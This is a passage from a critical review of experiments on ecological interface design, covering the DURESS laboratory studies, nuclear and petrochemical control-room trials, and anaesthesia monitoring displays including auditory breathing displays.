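Better performance during faults does not prove that people adapt better to new situations. Suppose P users need 10 minutes for a familiar task and 15 for an unfamiliar version of it, while P+F users need 8 and 12. The P+F users are faster on both, but each group takes 50% longer on the unfamiliar version. To show better adaptation, an experiment has to use the same measure on familiar and unfamiliar trials and find that the P+F group's performance drops less. The fault studies could not easily do this because they usually measured diagnosis accuracy, and a normal trial has no fault to diagnose.

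Hajdukiewicz and Vicente designed an experiment to meet this requirement. Sixteen engineering students, eight with each interface, each spent about 25 hours on 80 start-ups of DURESS II. They had to bring both temperatures and both outflows to their targets and hold them there for five minutes. The first 60 trials were normal apart from two. In the last 20, the experimenters multiplied the components' normal response times by factors from 0.1 to 10. A heater that normally completed nearly two-thirds of a change in 15 seconds might now take less than two seconds, or 150, to do the same.

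The changes increased completion times by 24 per cent for the P+F group and 43 per cent for the P group, a statistically significant difference. The P+F group was also faster on the normal trials, unlike in the earlier studies. But on the last normal trials, P+F users overshot their targets by more than P users did.

| Average increase on the altered trials | Total time | Time to first reach the targets | Time to settle afterwards |
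|---|---|---|---|
| P users, altered response times | 43% | 99% | 112% |
| P+F users, altered response times | 24% | 93% | 58% |

The total includes the five minutes of steady running that every successful trial required, so it rose by a smaller proportion than its other parts. Both groups took about twice as long to reach the targets. The P+F group's advantage came afterwards, when participants had to stop the plant from drifting out of range again. A display of the balances should help at this stage because it shows whether a reservoir is about to gain or lose water before its level has moved far.

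Hajdukiewicz and Vicente wanted to know whether P+F users did better because they controlled the plant at a higher level of the abstraction hierarchy. If an operator repeats the same valve and heater settings every time, a change in the plant's speed disturbs the flows and stores of mass and energy, whereas an operator who controls mass and energy varies the settings to keep those flows and stores on a similar path. They therefore measured how much each participant's path varied from trial to trial, both in the settings and in mass and energy.

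The results were in the expected direction. Six of the eight P+F users, but only two of the eight P users, were among the more consistent half in mass and energy, and the numbers were reversed for component settings. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight, so these results are only suggestive. Participants also wrote instructions for controlling the plant. In those written after the altered trials, all eight P+F users described adjusting their actions to the plant's speed, compared with four of the eight P users.

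Two P users performed well without the extra graphics. They had discovered that at steady state the first heater's setting should equal the demand on the first reservoir, and the second heater's setting should be a third of the demand on the second. The factor of a third makes sense if the feedwater is at 10 °C, because water for the first reservoir must then warm by 30 degrees to reach 40 °C, while water for the second must warm by only 10 degrees to reach 20 °C. The rule worked throughout because the target temperatures never changed. Changing them would have made the test harder for these two participants and perhaps tested the theory better.

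The experiment also tested a mild form of novelty, since slower valves leave the displayed mass and energy balances intact, whereas a leak upsets them. The result is good evidence that P+F users cope better when a familiar plant responds at an unfamiliar speed, but weaker evidence that they cope better with events that change the plant's structure.

### More information or better graphics

The P+F display contains more information than the P display, and it presents much of that information in shapes with emergent features, such as the funnel for the mass balance. If people do better with it, the cause could be the extra information, the shapes or the combination.

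Vicente anticipated a simpler version of this objection, that a display with more information had merely outperformed one with less. He replied that adding the current temperatures of major cities to the P display would not help anyone run the plant. He argued that the added information helped because it was relevant to the operator's goals.

The argument shows that extra information does not automatically help, which few critics would dispute, but it does not show that the abstraction hierarchy is needed to find the relevant information. An engineer who had never heard of the hierarchy might well add flow rates and a mass balance to the P display. The city temperatures example also does not address the graphics. A more informative comparison would give a third group all 34 variables as plain numbers or separate bars. If that group did as well as the P+F group, the shapes would be unnecessary.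 If it did no better than the P group, the information alone would not be enough.

Hajdukiewicz and Vicente investigated the graphics in a second experiment, in which 16 new participants all used the P+F interface. After 60 normal trials, the experimenters changed the scales on part of the display unpredictably from trial to trial, while the plant stayed the same. For half the participants, they changed the scales of the mass and energy graphics. Inflow and outflow no longer shared a scale, so a vertical side no longer meant that the two were equal. For the others, they changed the scales on individual components by the same physical amount and left the mass and energy graphics alone.

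Changing the mass and energy graphics increased completion times by 33 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the component scales. It also increased the time people needed to settle the plant after reaching the targets by 228 per cent, compared with 110 per cent in the other group. Most participants had evidently come to rely on the shapes. Two of the eight who lost them were hardly affected, and both described calculating what the graphics had previously shown.

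This experiment keeps the plant and the list of variables constant, so it isolates the effect of form better than any comparison of P with P+F. However, it probably exaggerates how much the shapes help. After 60 trials, participants had learned that a vertical line meant a steady volume, and the experiment then turned that line into a false cue instead of just removing it. People who had learned the same information from plain numbers might have performed somewhere between the two, or might have found rules of their own, as the two successful P users did.

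In the thesis, Vicente attributes the P+F display's advantage to a closer match with the way theoretical experts understand the plant, but he did not measure that match separately from performance. The same results would follow if the graphics only made the balances easier to see. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the display as a whole helps than for any one explanation of why.

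### Whether an experiment could count against the theory

Vicente and Rasmussen held that experiments should decide only a display's form, not its content. Taken strictly, this rule would protect the theory from unwelcome results, because a designer could attribute a P+F display's success to the hierarchy but its failure to the graphics.

In practice, Vicente was less protective of the theory. The 1992 paper uses diagnostic accuracy as an independent check on whether the P+F display was better. If the P+F display had done worse, the result would have been embarrassing, but it would not have shown which part of the theory was wrong, because the two displays differed in so many ways.

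An experimenter could test the content directly by keeping the same style of graphic and removing one function at a time. Without the energy balance, for example, people should still be able to use the mass balance to find a leak, but they should take longer to explain why a reservoir is cooling. If they explained it just as quickly, the analysis would have specified information they did not need.

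## Tests with professional operators in nuclear and petrochemical plants

The DURESS experiments mostly used students, and the whole plant fitted on one screen. Professional operators have years of practice, know their existing displays well, and can consult written procedures and colleagues, so an ecological display may help them less.

### The displays at Halden

The Halden Reactor Project in Norway has a full-scale simulator of a Swedish boiling-water reactor. The reactor boils water, the steam drives a turbine, and a condenser cooled by seawater turns the steam back into water for the reactor. Researchers from Halden and the universities of Toronto and Waterloo designed ecological displays for the turbine, the condenser and the feedwater system, but not for the reactor. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson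 and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of these displays with operators from the plant that the simulator copies.

In *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor*, Lau and Jamieson (2006) report that work domain analysis of the condenser alone took an analyst with no knowledge of nuclear plants about three months, plus ten days of an expert's time. The analysis produced seven abstraction hierarchies: one for the condenser systems as a whole, one for the relations between subsystems, and five for the components inside them. The abstract function level took the longest because a newcomer finds the governing laws hard to learn and check.

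*Design of Advanced Graphical Displays for the Turbine-Generator Systems* (Kwok and Burns, 2006) leaves control systems, valve actuators and sensors out of its turbine model because maintenance and field staff usually deal with faults in them. Leaving them out saved work, but an operator may want to check some of them when a reading looks wrong.

The experiment compared three sets of displays. The traditional ones reproduced the plant's original wall panels on a screen. The advanced ones kept the diagrams of pipes and valves, but process experts had added small trend graphs and some configural graphics. The ecological ones followed ecological interface design, though crews using them still had traditional displays for the reactor side. All three sets had the same alarms, general layout and way of operating the controls.

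This is a harder test than the comparison of P and P+F interfaces, because the ecological displays had to outperform advanced displays that people with long experience of the plant had already improved by other means.

### Six crews, six scenarios

Six licensed crews took part, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The results cover only the turbine operators. Two of the people in that role were working as reactor operators at the time, but all reactor operators at the plant hold or have held a turbine licence.

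Each crew had seven hours of training and then ran six scenarios over two days. The plant's procedures could resolve the failures in three of the scenarios but not in the other three. Each crew used each set of displays once with each kind of scenario, and the order varied between crews.

A scenario began with a detection phase of five to ten minutes, in which something was going wrong but no alarm had sounded. The researchers then froze the simulator briefly so that operators could fill in a questionnaire. In the mitigation phase that followed, an alarm sounded within the first minute, and the crew had 30 to 40 minutes to deal with the disturbance.

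Process experts defined a good response to each scenario in advance and divided it into items worth up to three points each. For example, noticing a falling level early could earn three points, and noticing it late could earn one. An expert watched each run and awarded the points, and the score was the unweighted average of the items.

This kind of scoring detects omissions and poor strategies that measuring time alone would miss. But it measures agreement with the experts' solution, and when an event has no procedure, an operator might find a sound solution that the experts had not considered. The expert awarding the points could presumably also see which displays the crew was using.

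### The adjustment for workload

A high score can reflect good problem solving or just the ability to keep up with a busy scenario. Lau and colleagues wanted to measure problem solving, so they asked operators to rate each phase on five kinds of difficulty, including time pressure and simultaneous tasks. They then used analysis of covariance to estimate how scores varied with the ratings and to compare the displays as if every run had been equally difficult.

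The adjustment is open to question because one of the five items covers vague or ambiguous displays and missing information, problems that a better display should fix. Operators' ratings also favoured both the advanced and the ecological displays over the traditional ones. If a display helps partly by making the work easier, the adjustment removes that part of the benefit. The adjusted scores may therefore understate how much the newer displays helped. It is hard to tell by how much, because Lau and colleagues report only adjusted scores in this paper.

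### Better at noticing, no better at fixing

The table gives the main statistical tests. F is the ratio of the variation between conditions to the unexplained variation, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if the displays did not have the effect being tested.

| Question | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Did scores differ between displays overall? | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Did the difference depend on whether procedures covered the event? | 1.97 | 0.19 |
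| Did it depend on the phase, detection or mitigation? | 8.09 | below 0.01 |
| Did it depend on procedures and phase together? | 6.08 | 0.02 |

The main result is the three-way interaction in the last row, F(2,9) = 6.08, which accounted for 12 per cent of the variance in scores. Operators scored markedly higher with the ecological displays only before the first alarm in events that the procedures did not cover. Lau and colleagues considered the other differences negligible.

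The researchers expected the ecological displays to do better than the other two sets, most of all in the scenarios without procedures. But there was no overall effect, and once the alarms had sounded, operators dealt with unanticipated events about equally well on all three sets of displays.

Lau and colleagues offer two explanations. Much of the mitigation phase consists of carrying out a plan, which is rule-based work even when the plan is new. The ecological displays also had no special way of taking control actions, so operators controlled the plant in the same way whichever display they used. The alarms may be a third reason, since every crew had the same alarm displays and could learn from them that something was wrong without the ecological graphics.

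These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the result was known. The DURESS studies had found gains in diagnosing and compensating for faults as well as detecting them, so the Halden result supports only part of what the laboratory work suggested. That part is still useful, because an operator who notices a disturbance before the first alarm has more time to respond and usually a smaller problem.

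### What six crews can establish

Every crew used all three sets of displays, so differences in skill between crews mostly cancel out, and six crews provide more information than if each had used only one set. But the decisive comparison includes only 18 runs, six for each set of displays. No crew faced the same event twice, and if the runs were spread evenly, only two crews would have faced any given event with any given display. One lucky detection could noticeably shift the averages.

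The three events are also a small sample. The analysis accounts for variation between crews but not between events, so the result strictly applies only to these three. Testing many more would take a lot of work, because experts have to prepare each event and a crew needs most of an hour to run it.

Findings of no difference are even weaker evidence, since an experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. Training may also have put the ecological displays at a disadvantage. The crews had seven hours with them, hardly enough to form the habits Rasmussen wanted operators to have before a test, whereas the traditional displays resembled the panels in their own plant.

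The study is therefore fairly good evidence that ecological displays can help licensed operators in a realistic control room when no procedure fits the situation, but it doesn't reliably show how large or general the benefit is.

The project also measured situation awareness, meaning how well operators understand the state of the plant and where it is heading. In *Supporting situation awareness through ecological interface design*, Burns, Jamieson and colleagues (2007) found that operators had better awareness with ecological displays than with traditional ones in events the plant was not designed for, where they could not rely on procedures. They found no advantage when procedures were available, and recommended adding task-based displays for work with procedures. According to *Application of Ecological Interface Design in NPP Operator Support System* (Anokhin, Ivkin and Dorokhovich, 2017),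 a later journal article by Burns and colleagues (2008) concluded that ecological displays could be very effective in combination with traditional and task-based ones.

This agrees with the performance scores, but it comes from the same experiment, so it does not replicate them. Kwok (2007) studied six crews from the same plant in the thesis *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant* and was more reserved. Using three measures of awareness, Kwok concluded that operators new to the ecological displays reached levels comparable to those of operators with traditional ones, and expected a benefit to appear with more training. The two accounts need not conflict, because a gain confined to unanticipated events could disappear in an overall comparison. Still, the awareness results add only a little to the case for ecological displays.

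### Removing one level at a time

Like the P and P+F interfaces, the Halden displays differed in both content and graphics. Dong-Han Ham and Wan Chul Yoon separated content from graphics by using only words and numbers in every display. *The Effects of Providing Functionally Abstracted Information in Process Control Tasks* (Ham and Yoon, 2000) describes their three experiments with university students on a simulated secondary cooling system of a nuclear plant.

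The simplest display covered the plant's purposes and its physical variables, much like the P interface. Other versions added generalized function (processes such as heating, cooling and the flow of water), abstract function (the mass and energy balances of the steam generators and condensers), or both. Comparing these versions comes close to testing the hierarchy's content, which the DURESS experiments did not do.

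In the first experiment, both additions helped participants diagnose faults, but generalized function helped more than the balances did. This result fits slightly poorly with ecological interface design, whose best-known graphics show balances. Ham and Yoon's explanation is that participants who had the balances without the processes beneath them could see that energy was not going where it should, but had no direct way to trace the problem to a particular heater or pump.

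The second experiment added the balances to a display that already included generalized function, which made no difference to diagnosis on most measures. In the third, participants had to run the plant and compensate for faults as well as diagnose them. The balances clearly helped in this experiment, and helped considerably more when the display grouped items by their means-ends links.

Ham and Yoon conclude that a display should include every level and show the links between them. The third experiment supports this, but the second barely does. Between the two experiments they also made the grouping more explicit, so, as they acknowledge, the results are hard to combine. It is safer to conclude that the value of the upper levels depends on the task. *The effects of presenting functionally abstracted information in fault diagnosis tasks* (Ham and Yoon, 2001) likewise reports that the usefulness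 of this information depended on how complex the diagnosis was.

These results answer one objection to the DURESS experiments, that all of the P+F interface's success might come from its graphics, because functional information helped even as plain text. In *Experimental study on the effects of visualized functionally abstracted information*, Ham, Yoon and Han (2008) later presented functional information in shapes with emergent features and found that this helped people control the plant more efficiently and safely.

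### From a whole plant to a single vessel

Including every level becomes harder as the plant grows. In 1995, Itoh, Sakuma and Monta published a Toshiba interface design that applied the same principles to a boiling-water reactor plant. It combined mass and energy balances with a diagram of the Rankine cycle, the loop in which water boils, drives the turbine, condenses and returns. Anokhin and colleagues report that people who tried it typically found it too crowded to understand the situation easily, though they said it would suit novices building a mental model of the plant.

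The Russian engineers Alexey Anokhin and Alexey Ivkin studied a much smaller system, the drum-separators of the Leningrad nuclear plant. These are horizontal vessels about 30 metres long in which steam from the reactor separates from water before going to the turbines. If the water level rises or falls too far, the protection system cuts the reactor's power or shuts it down. An automatic controller normally holds the level, but operators take over at low power or when the controller fails. A review of operating experience had found 12 events at three plants in which operators made errors in this task.

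The water level is a misleading cue because adding feedwater at first lowers it. The feedwater is colder than the mixture of steam and water in the vessel, so some of the steam condenses and the mixture shrinks. An operator who makes the obvious response to a falling level, letting in more feedwater, therefore sees it fall further and adds still more. After one trip through the reactor that water has heated up, and the level rises sharply, possibly past the upper limit, even if the operator has cut the flow in the meantime.

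The display shows the material balance much as the DURESS funnel does, with a line connecting a bar for outgoing steam to a bar for net incoming water. Between the bars, a circle shows the water level, its course over the past three minutes and a forecast for the next three. A countdown appears when the level is heading for a limit.

In *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*, Anokhin and Ivkin report a four-month trial on the plant's training simulator. Six licensed operators each did four exercises and three realistic scenarios, once with the conventional panels and once with the ecological display, giving 42 pairs of runs. They finished sooner with the ecological display in about 80 per cent of the pairs, often in half the time or less, and made their first response sooner in 92 per cent. The protection system intervened eight times with the conventional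 panels, including four full reactor shutdowns, and twice with the ecological display, with no shutdowns.

These effects are much larger than those at Halden, but the comparison between displays is less fair. In the exercises, operators always used the conventional panels first, so they had already practised the same disturbance when they used the new display. The same seems to be true of the scenarios. The conventional instruments were also spread around the room. Operators kept walking from the control desk to panels at the back to read meters, whereas with the new display they could stay at the desk. Any screen that collected the right readings in one place would have saved some of that time. The forecast may have helped too, and a designer could add one to a conventional display.

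Anokhin and Ivkin found that the ecological interface's advantage shrank in the realistic scenarios, particularly when the automatic controller failed. Operators had no direct sign that the controller's commands were wrong, so they waited until an imbalance appeared before stepping in. Anokhin and Ivkin suggested adding a graphic to make a mismatch between the commands and the water level easy to see.

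The balance line could also mislead operators. It marks the flow at which supply will match demand, but an operator who jumps straight to that flow from far below can cause the swing in level that the display should help to prevent. The forecast would show this swing, but an operator under time pressure might ignore it. Anokhin and Ivkin therefore proposed a second line to mark a safe intermediate target. The mass balance was correct, but it isn't the only constraint on the level, and a display that makes one constraint very easy to see may draw attention away from the others.

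A second trial followed at the simulator of the Smolensk plant. Most operators across the two plants were very sceptical, especially the most experienced. The operators doubted that an ecological display could replace the usual plant diagrams, although their results in complex situations were better with it. Anokhin and colleagues shared one of their worries, that switching between two styles of display could cause errors. If it does, the mixed arrangement at Halden may have worsened the results with its ecological displays, but no experiment has measured this.

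### Adding tasks to the work domain

In the petrochemical industry, Greg Jamieson tested whether an ecological display works better if its designers also analyse tasks. The original method avoids starting from tasks, but most of an operator's day consists of foreseen events that plants already have procedures for.

Work domain analysis and task analysis produce different display requirements even for a simple plant. For a tank with a heater, work domain analysis requires the display to show the energy balance, which governs the temperature whatever happens. Task analysis of a start-up requires it to show whether water covers the heater yet, what the target level is and which step comes next. An operator could work some of this out from a good display of the constraints, but reading it directly is quicker during a start-up.

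Jamieson and colleagues applied several methods of analysis to one petrochemical process, pooled the resulting information requirements and designed an interface that met them all. Jamieson also created a second interface from work domain analysis alone. Professional operators then used these interfaces or the plant's existing displays in an industrial simulator to monitor the process and to diagnose and respond to several types of event.

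In *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007), operators using the purely ecological interface completed trials faster and took fewer control actions than those using the existing displays. Operators using the combined interface were also faster and took fewer control actions, and they diagnosed faults better and had higher performance scores.

Fewer actions are a good sign when the work also takes less time. In a plant where each adjustment disturbs something else, an operator who misjudges the first one has to make several more to correct it.

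The reported improvement in diagnosis in Jamieson's experiment is more surprising because it came with the task information. In the laboratory, better diagnosis was the clearest benefit of the P+F interface, and the abstraction hierarchy should provide it. The difference may be because professionals judge a reading against what they expect at the current stage of a job. A target or normal range lets them judge whether the missing energy shown by a balance matters at that stage. The combined interface also contained more information, so the experiment does not prove that task analysis was responsible for the improvement.

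Task information would not necessarily help in an event that nobody has foreseen. The ecological displays at Halden drew on no task analysis, and they helped in precisely the events that no procedure covered. Together, the two experiments suggest that displays should provide task information for the work that designers can foresee and show the constraints of the plant for the rest. Lau and colleagues drew a similar lesson and called for tests of displays that combine the two.

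### What control rooms use now

Current control rooms provide plenty of task information but less about how the plant's functions fit together. *Eye-Tracking Evidence for TACOM-Based Assessment of Procedural Task Complexity* (2026) describes a training and research simulator for a pressurised water reactor. The simulator's six screens show plant parameters, alarms, and pages of procedures and controls, and different steps of a procedure can bring up different pages. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory* (2025), an interview study of nuclear operators, reports sources of stress that include crowded digital panels, frequent switching between screens, and critical data buried several layers down.

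The petrochemical industry looked much the same a decade ago. For *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations*, Schwartz, Ikuma and Harvey (2015) visited control rooms and interviewed operators. None of the interfaces they reviewed helped operators make decisions. The systems supplied data that operators had to put together themselves.

Little public evidence suggests that any nuclear control room has adopted ecological interface design as a whole. In 2008, Lau and colleagues wrote that the industry had yet to adopt it widely. *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain* (2008), their journal account of the Halden experiment, attributed this to a shortage of realistic tests. Anokhin and colleagues met a practical obstacle because standard control room software did not support their unusual graphics. They had to write their own software, along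 with a tool for checking that each shape behaved properly over the full range of values.

Researchers continue to build prototype interfaces. *The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time* (2025) describes one that shows whether radiation is within its safety limits, the plant's main variables, and the supply of cooling water compared with demand. The researchers built it for an experiment on attention, not for a working plant.

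Parts of the method may be used more widely than its name. Anokhin and colleagues note that many researchers avoid the word "ecological" because outsiders are wary of it, and say "advanced" or "high performance" displays instead. The advanced displays at Halden also had configural graphics, although their designers had not followed the method. A control room may therefore have a balance graphic even though nobody analysed the work domain.

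Small modular reactors let designers start afresh. They also change the operators' job, because in some designs, such as NuScale's, one crew supervises several reactors from a single room. The operators at Halden and Leningrad each supervised one reactor, so their results do not show whether an ecological display would help a crew notice which of several reactors has begun to drift.

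## Displays for anaesthesia and patient monitoring

An anaesthetist's work resembles a plant operator's. During an operation, drugs keep the patient unconscious and often paralysed, and a ventilator may take over the breathing. The anaesthetist watches the monitor, adjusts drugs and fluids, and steps in when something goes wrong. The monitor usually shows each measured variable as a separate trace or number, so the anaesthetist has to work out how the variables are related. But the work domain is a human body, and some assumptions that hold for a plant do not apply.

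### A plant that nobody designed

An analyst can ask engineers what a pump is for, but nobody designed the body, so its purposes have to be inferred from physiology and are sometimes unclear. A fever, for example, may be a failure of temperature control or part of the defence against an infection. Patients also differ, so a blood pressure that suits a healthy young adult may be too low for someone whose pressure has been high for years. Sanderson (2006), in *The multimodal world of medical monitoring displays*, adds that clinicians have few sensors and do not fully know how to model physiology in general, let alone that of an individual patient.

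In *Modeling a Medical Environment* (2001), Hajdukiewicz, Vicente and colleagues applied the abstraction hierarchy to the patient. They argued that existing models of medical reasoning might be biologically accurate but had limitations for human problem solving, especially in unanticipated situations. They worked through a critical event in an operating room, then used the hierarchy to map the staff's roles and responsibilities and the available sensors and controls.

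Work domain models of the patient have levels for purposes, balances, processes, physiology and anatomy. For the circulation, the purpose might be to keep cells supplied with oxygen. At the level of balances, the oxygen delivered must at least match the oxygen consumed. The processes include pumping blood and loading it with oxygen in the lungs. The physiology level describes what the heart and vessels do, and the anatomy level describes their structure and position.

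One relation at the level of physiology is, approximately,

blood pressure = cardiac output × vascular resistance

Cardiac output is the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute, which equals the heart rate times the volume of each beat. Vascular resistance is how strongly the vessels oppose the flow. The table gives illustrative values, with resistance in mmHg per litre per minute. The last two rows show the state before the body reacts.

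| | Heart rate (per minute) | Volume per beat | Cardiac output | Resistance | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 | 75 ml | 6.0 l/min | 15 | 90 mmHg |
| Bleeding, with the body compensating | 100 | 45 ml | 4.5 l/min | 20 | 90 mmHg |
| Drugs have relaxed the vessels | 80 | 75 ml | 6.0 l/min | 10 | 60 mmHg |
| The heart has weakened | 80 | 50 ml | 4.0 l/min | 15 | 60 mmHg |

A bleeding patient can have a normal blood pressure because the heart speeds up and the vessels tighten. But if blood flow falls from 6 to 4.5 litres a minute, oxygen delivery falls from 1,200 to 900 ml a minute, since a litre of blood normally carries about 200 ml of oxygen. The anaesthetist therefore needs to see flow and oxygen balance as well as pressure.

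The pressure is equally low in the last two rows, but the remedies differ. A drug that tightens the vessels would correct the first problem, but in the second it would make a weak heart pump against more resistance. A display that separates flow from resistance would help the anaesthetist choose.

However, such a display cannot reveal faults the way the DURESS mass balance reveals a leak, because no sensor measures vascular resistance. The monitor calculates resistance from pressure and flow, so the equation balances even when one of the readings is wrong.

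The body's reflexes are also hard to model because, as Sanderson notes, the standard form of work domain analysis does not easily capture internal control loops. This matters most in intensive care, where the patient's own regulation may have failed, and it led Miller to propose a different framework for analysing such patients. Analysts could instead treat reflexes as Naikar treats automatic controllers, by including what they can do but not what they are doing at a given moment. The display would still have to show how hard the body was working to keep blood pressure normal.

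### Two displays against a strip chart

In 1997, Effken, Kim and Shaw published an early test of ecological displays for the circulation. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* (Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues, 2020) describes the test in a review of 16 studies. The conventional display was a strip chart with separate graphs of three pressures, cardiac output and resistance. One ecological display drew parts of the circulation as balloons that swelled and shrank. The other showed the causes of a disturbance. It plotted heart strength on the vertical axis and resistance on the horizontal axis, and a square grew or shrank with the amount of fluid. The ideal state was where the axes crossed.

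Six experienced nurses and six student nurses used simulated drugs to bring a simulated patient's readings back to normal. With the ecological displays, both groups started treatment sooner, used fewer drugs and kept the readings within the target range for longer than with the strip chart. The students using the ecological displays did as well as the experienced nurses using the strip chart.

Andrade and colleagues point out that the strip chart did not resemble a real monitor. The experimenters had also replaced clinical terms with generic ones, such as "resistance" for systemic vascular resistance, so that people without clinical experience could take part. This may have reduced the experienced nurses' advantage. The simulation also favoured the ecological displays because a computer model of a patient contains an exact value for heart strength, which somebody at the bedside would have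 to estimate.

Effken and colleagues tested another display in 2008, and this one followed the hierarchy closely. They first did a cognitive work analysis of how intensive care nurses manage oxygen. The display had cellular oxygenation at the top, then the balance of oxygen delivery and consumption, then processes such as cardiac output, and then physiological variables such as heart rate and resistance. Thirty-two intensive care nurses used this display and a set of separate bar graphs to detect changes and treat simulated patients.

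The ecological display did not help the nurses start treatment sooner or make the work feel easier. The time they kept the readings in range varied with the number of variables on the screen and the order of the trials. This fits the theory poorly, because the display with the more explicit basis in work analysis did worse than its predecessor. Perhaps the nurses could solve these problems by correcting whichever bar was out of range, without reasoning about causes. If so, the experiment did not test whether the hierarchy supports that reasoning.

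### Safer but slower

Results with trained anaesthetists were also mixed. *Ergonomic evaluation of an ecological interface and a profilogram display* (Jungk, 1999) compared an ecological display with a trend display and a "profilogram", a set of bars showing how far each variable has strayed from normal. Twenty anaesthetists had to bring a simulated circulation from a random starting state to an ideal one by adjusting heart rate, blood volume, the force of the heartbeat and the tension of the vessels.

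The anaesthetists failed in 37 per cent of runs with the trend display, 19 per cent with the profilogram and 13 per cent with the ecological display. If the 113 runs were split equally among the displays, that is about 14 failures with the trend display and 5 with the ecological one. But they took longer and made more adjustments with the two new displays, whereas the operators in Jamieson's petrochemical study made fewer adjustments.

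Jungk concluded that the trend display led to more effective solutions, probably because the anaesthetists had used such displays for years. However, Jungk found the ecological display encouraging for safety. The anaesthetists concentrated on pressure in the heart's left atrium when using the trend display, but did so less with the ecological display. If they were considering the circulation as a whole, that could explain why they failed less often but took longer with the ecological display.

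*Evaluation of two new ecological interface approaches for the anesthesia workplace* (Jungk, 2000) describes the next experiment, which was closer to real anaesthesia and added a display of 35 variables to a simulator's ordinary monitors. Sixteen anaesthetists each gave one simulated anaesthetic with the extra display and one without. Each time, they had to identify either blood loss or a leak in the cuff that seals the breathing tube in the windpipe. Eye tracking then guided a redesign, which eight anaesthetists tested.

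| Displays | Cuff leak identified | Mean time | Blood loss identified | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monitors | 6 of 8 | 222 s | 8 of 8 | 217 s |
| With the first ecological display | 7 of 8 | 65 s | 5 of 8 | 215 s |
| With the redesigned display | 7 of 8 | 70 s | 8 of 8 | 147 s |

The first ecological display made the cuff leak much easier to find, but three of eight anaesthetists missed the blood loss, which everyone had found with the ordinary monitors alone. Those monitors were still available, but the anaesthetists used the ecological display as their main source of information 43 per cent of the time, so it may have drawn their attention away from readings that would have revealed the bleeding.

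The redesign apparently solved this problem, but the designers tested it on the same two incidents that had guided their changes, so a different incident might have exposed another gap. They also compared the redesign's users with the earlier groups instead of running a new control group.

### Ecological displays and merely graphical ones

Sanderson regards work domain analysis as a defining requirement of ecological interface design. Without it, a display is a configural graphic, as are many medical displays inspired by the method. The word "ecological" in a paper's title does not show that the analysis was done. Jungk's second paper, for example, defines the principle as showing all the information needed for a decision in a single display, which does not require analysing constraints.

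The best-known graphical displays come from the University of Utah. One shows the circulation as a pipe running from the veins through the lungs to the arteries. The height of each segment shows a pressure or another variable, and the colour changes from blue to red as the blood picks up oxygen. In *Evaluation of a cardiovascular display in a high fidelity simulator*, Drews, Westenskow and colleagues (2003) asked 20 anaesthetists to take over the care of a simulated patient and gave half of them this display.

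In a prostate operation with heavy blood loss, the heart muscle began to run short of blood. Anaesthetists with the graphic noticed this two minutes sooner than those without it and began treatment after 2.5 minutes instead of 4.9. In a hip replacement in which the patient reacted to mismatched blood, the groups did not differ significantly. According to Andrade and colleagues, the anaesthetists had overlooked the segments for vascular resistance, which could have led them to the diagnosis, and the designers made those segments more prominent.

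The control group saw the same variables displayed as numbers, so the advantage in the prostate operation probably came from the graphic rather than from extra information. Few of the DURESS experiments can support a similar inference.

Albert and colleagues tested a revised version of the graphic on 16 anaesthetists in 2007. *Evaluations of physiological monitoring displays* (Görges and Staggers, 2008) reports that it improved performance in scenarios involving mild pain, a heart attack and failure of the left side of the heart, but not in those involving severe blood loss or acute lung failure.

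Other graphics also helped with only some incidents. In a test with 19 anaesthetists, those who had a lung-shaped display dealt with two of five breathing problems faster. They made more wrong diagnoses in two of the others, although the difference could have been due to chance. The anaesthetist George Blike's display combined heart and vessel readings into two shapes and reduced diagnostic errors compared with plain numbers. Zhang and colleagues then compared it with a commercial monitor in four scenarios. Twelve anaesthetists perceived the patient's current readings better with the commercial monitor in three scenarios, and understood the patient's condition better with Blike's display in one.

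Görges and Staggers counted 31 studies of new displays, 12 of them at Utah. Participants were faster with the new display in 18 of the 31 studies, and more accurate in 13 of the 19 counted for accuracy. The review pools all kinds of new display, so these totals are weak evidence about work domain analysis. They may also overstate the benefit of the graphics. An experiment with five scenarios and two measures involves ten comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and the display had no effect, there would still be a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent level.

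Medical studies provide fair evidence that a well-chosen graphic can help with particular incidents, but much weaker evidence that work domain analysis is a better way to find such graphics. Sanderson suggested that the analysis might make a display's effects more predictable. The studies so far have not compared a display derived from the analysis with an equally polished one designed without it.

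### Hearing the patient breathe

An anaesthetist who is inserting a tube or drawing up a drug can't watch a screen but can still listen. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen saturation through the skin, beep with each heartbeat, and the pitch falls as saturation falls. Sanderson cites an experiment in which anaesthetists noticed falling saturation sooner with this changing pitch than with a fixed tone, although another study found that they tended to overestimate saturation.

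In *Sonification Supports Eyes-Free Respiratory Monitoring and Task Time-Sharing*, Watson and Sanderson (2004) extended the idea to breathing. Their display plays a higher tone as the patient breathes in and a lower one as the patient breathes out. Loudness follows the flow of air, and the pitch of both tones follows the carbon dioxide in the exhaled breath. The volume of air in a breath is its flow added up over time, so a shallow breath sounds quieter, shorter or both. The sound thus combines related variables, much as a configural graphic does.

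Sanderson reports that anaesthetists who monitored a simulated patient while doing arithmetic judged the patient's condition as accurately from sound alone as from a visual display, and did the arithmetic better with sound. In a study by Seagull and colleagues, participants also did better on the second task when they monitored by sound, but they detected changes in the patient faster with the visual display. These participants had no medical training, which may explain why the two results differ.

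Breathing also seems harder to follow by ear than oxygen saturation. In *Monitoring the Anesthetized Patient*, Crawford, Savill and Sanderson (2003) note that listeners had identified changes less well from the breathing sounds than from the pulse oximeter, possibly because breathing varies more and its variables tend to change together. Operating rooms are also noisy, and everyone in the room, including the surgeon, has to hear the display.

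This work exposed a gap in the original method, because work domain analysis identifies what information the anaesthetist needs but not whether they will be free to look at a display when they need it. Sanderson therefore wants designers to also use the later phases of cognitive work analysis.

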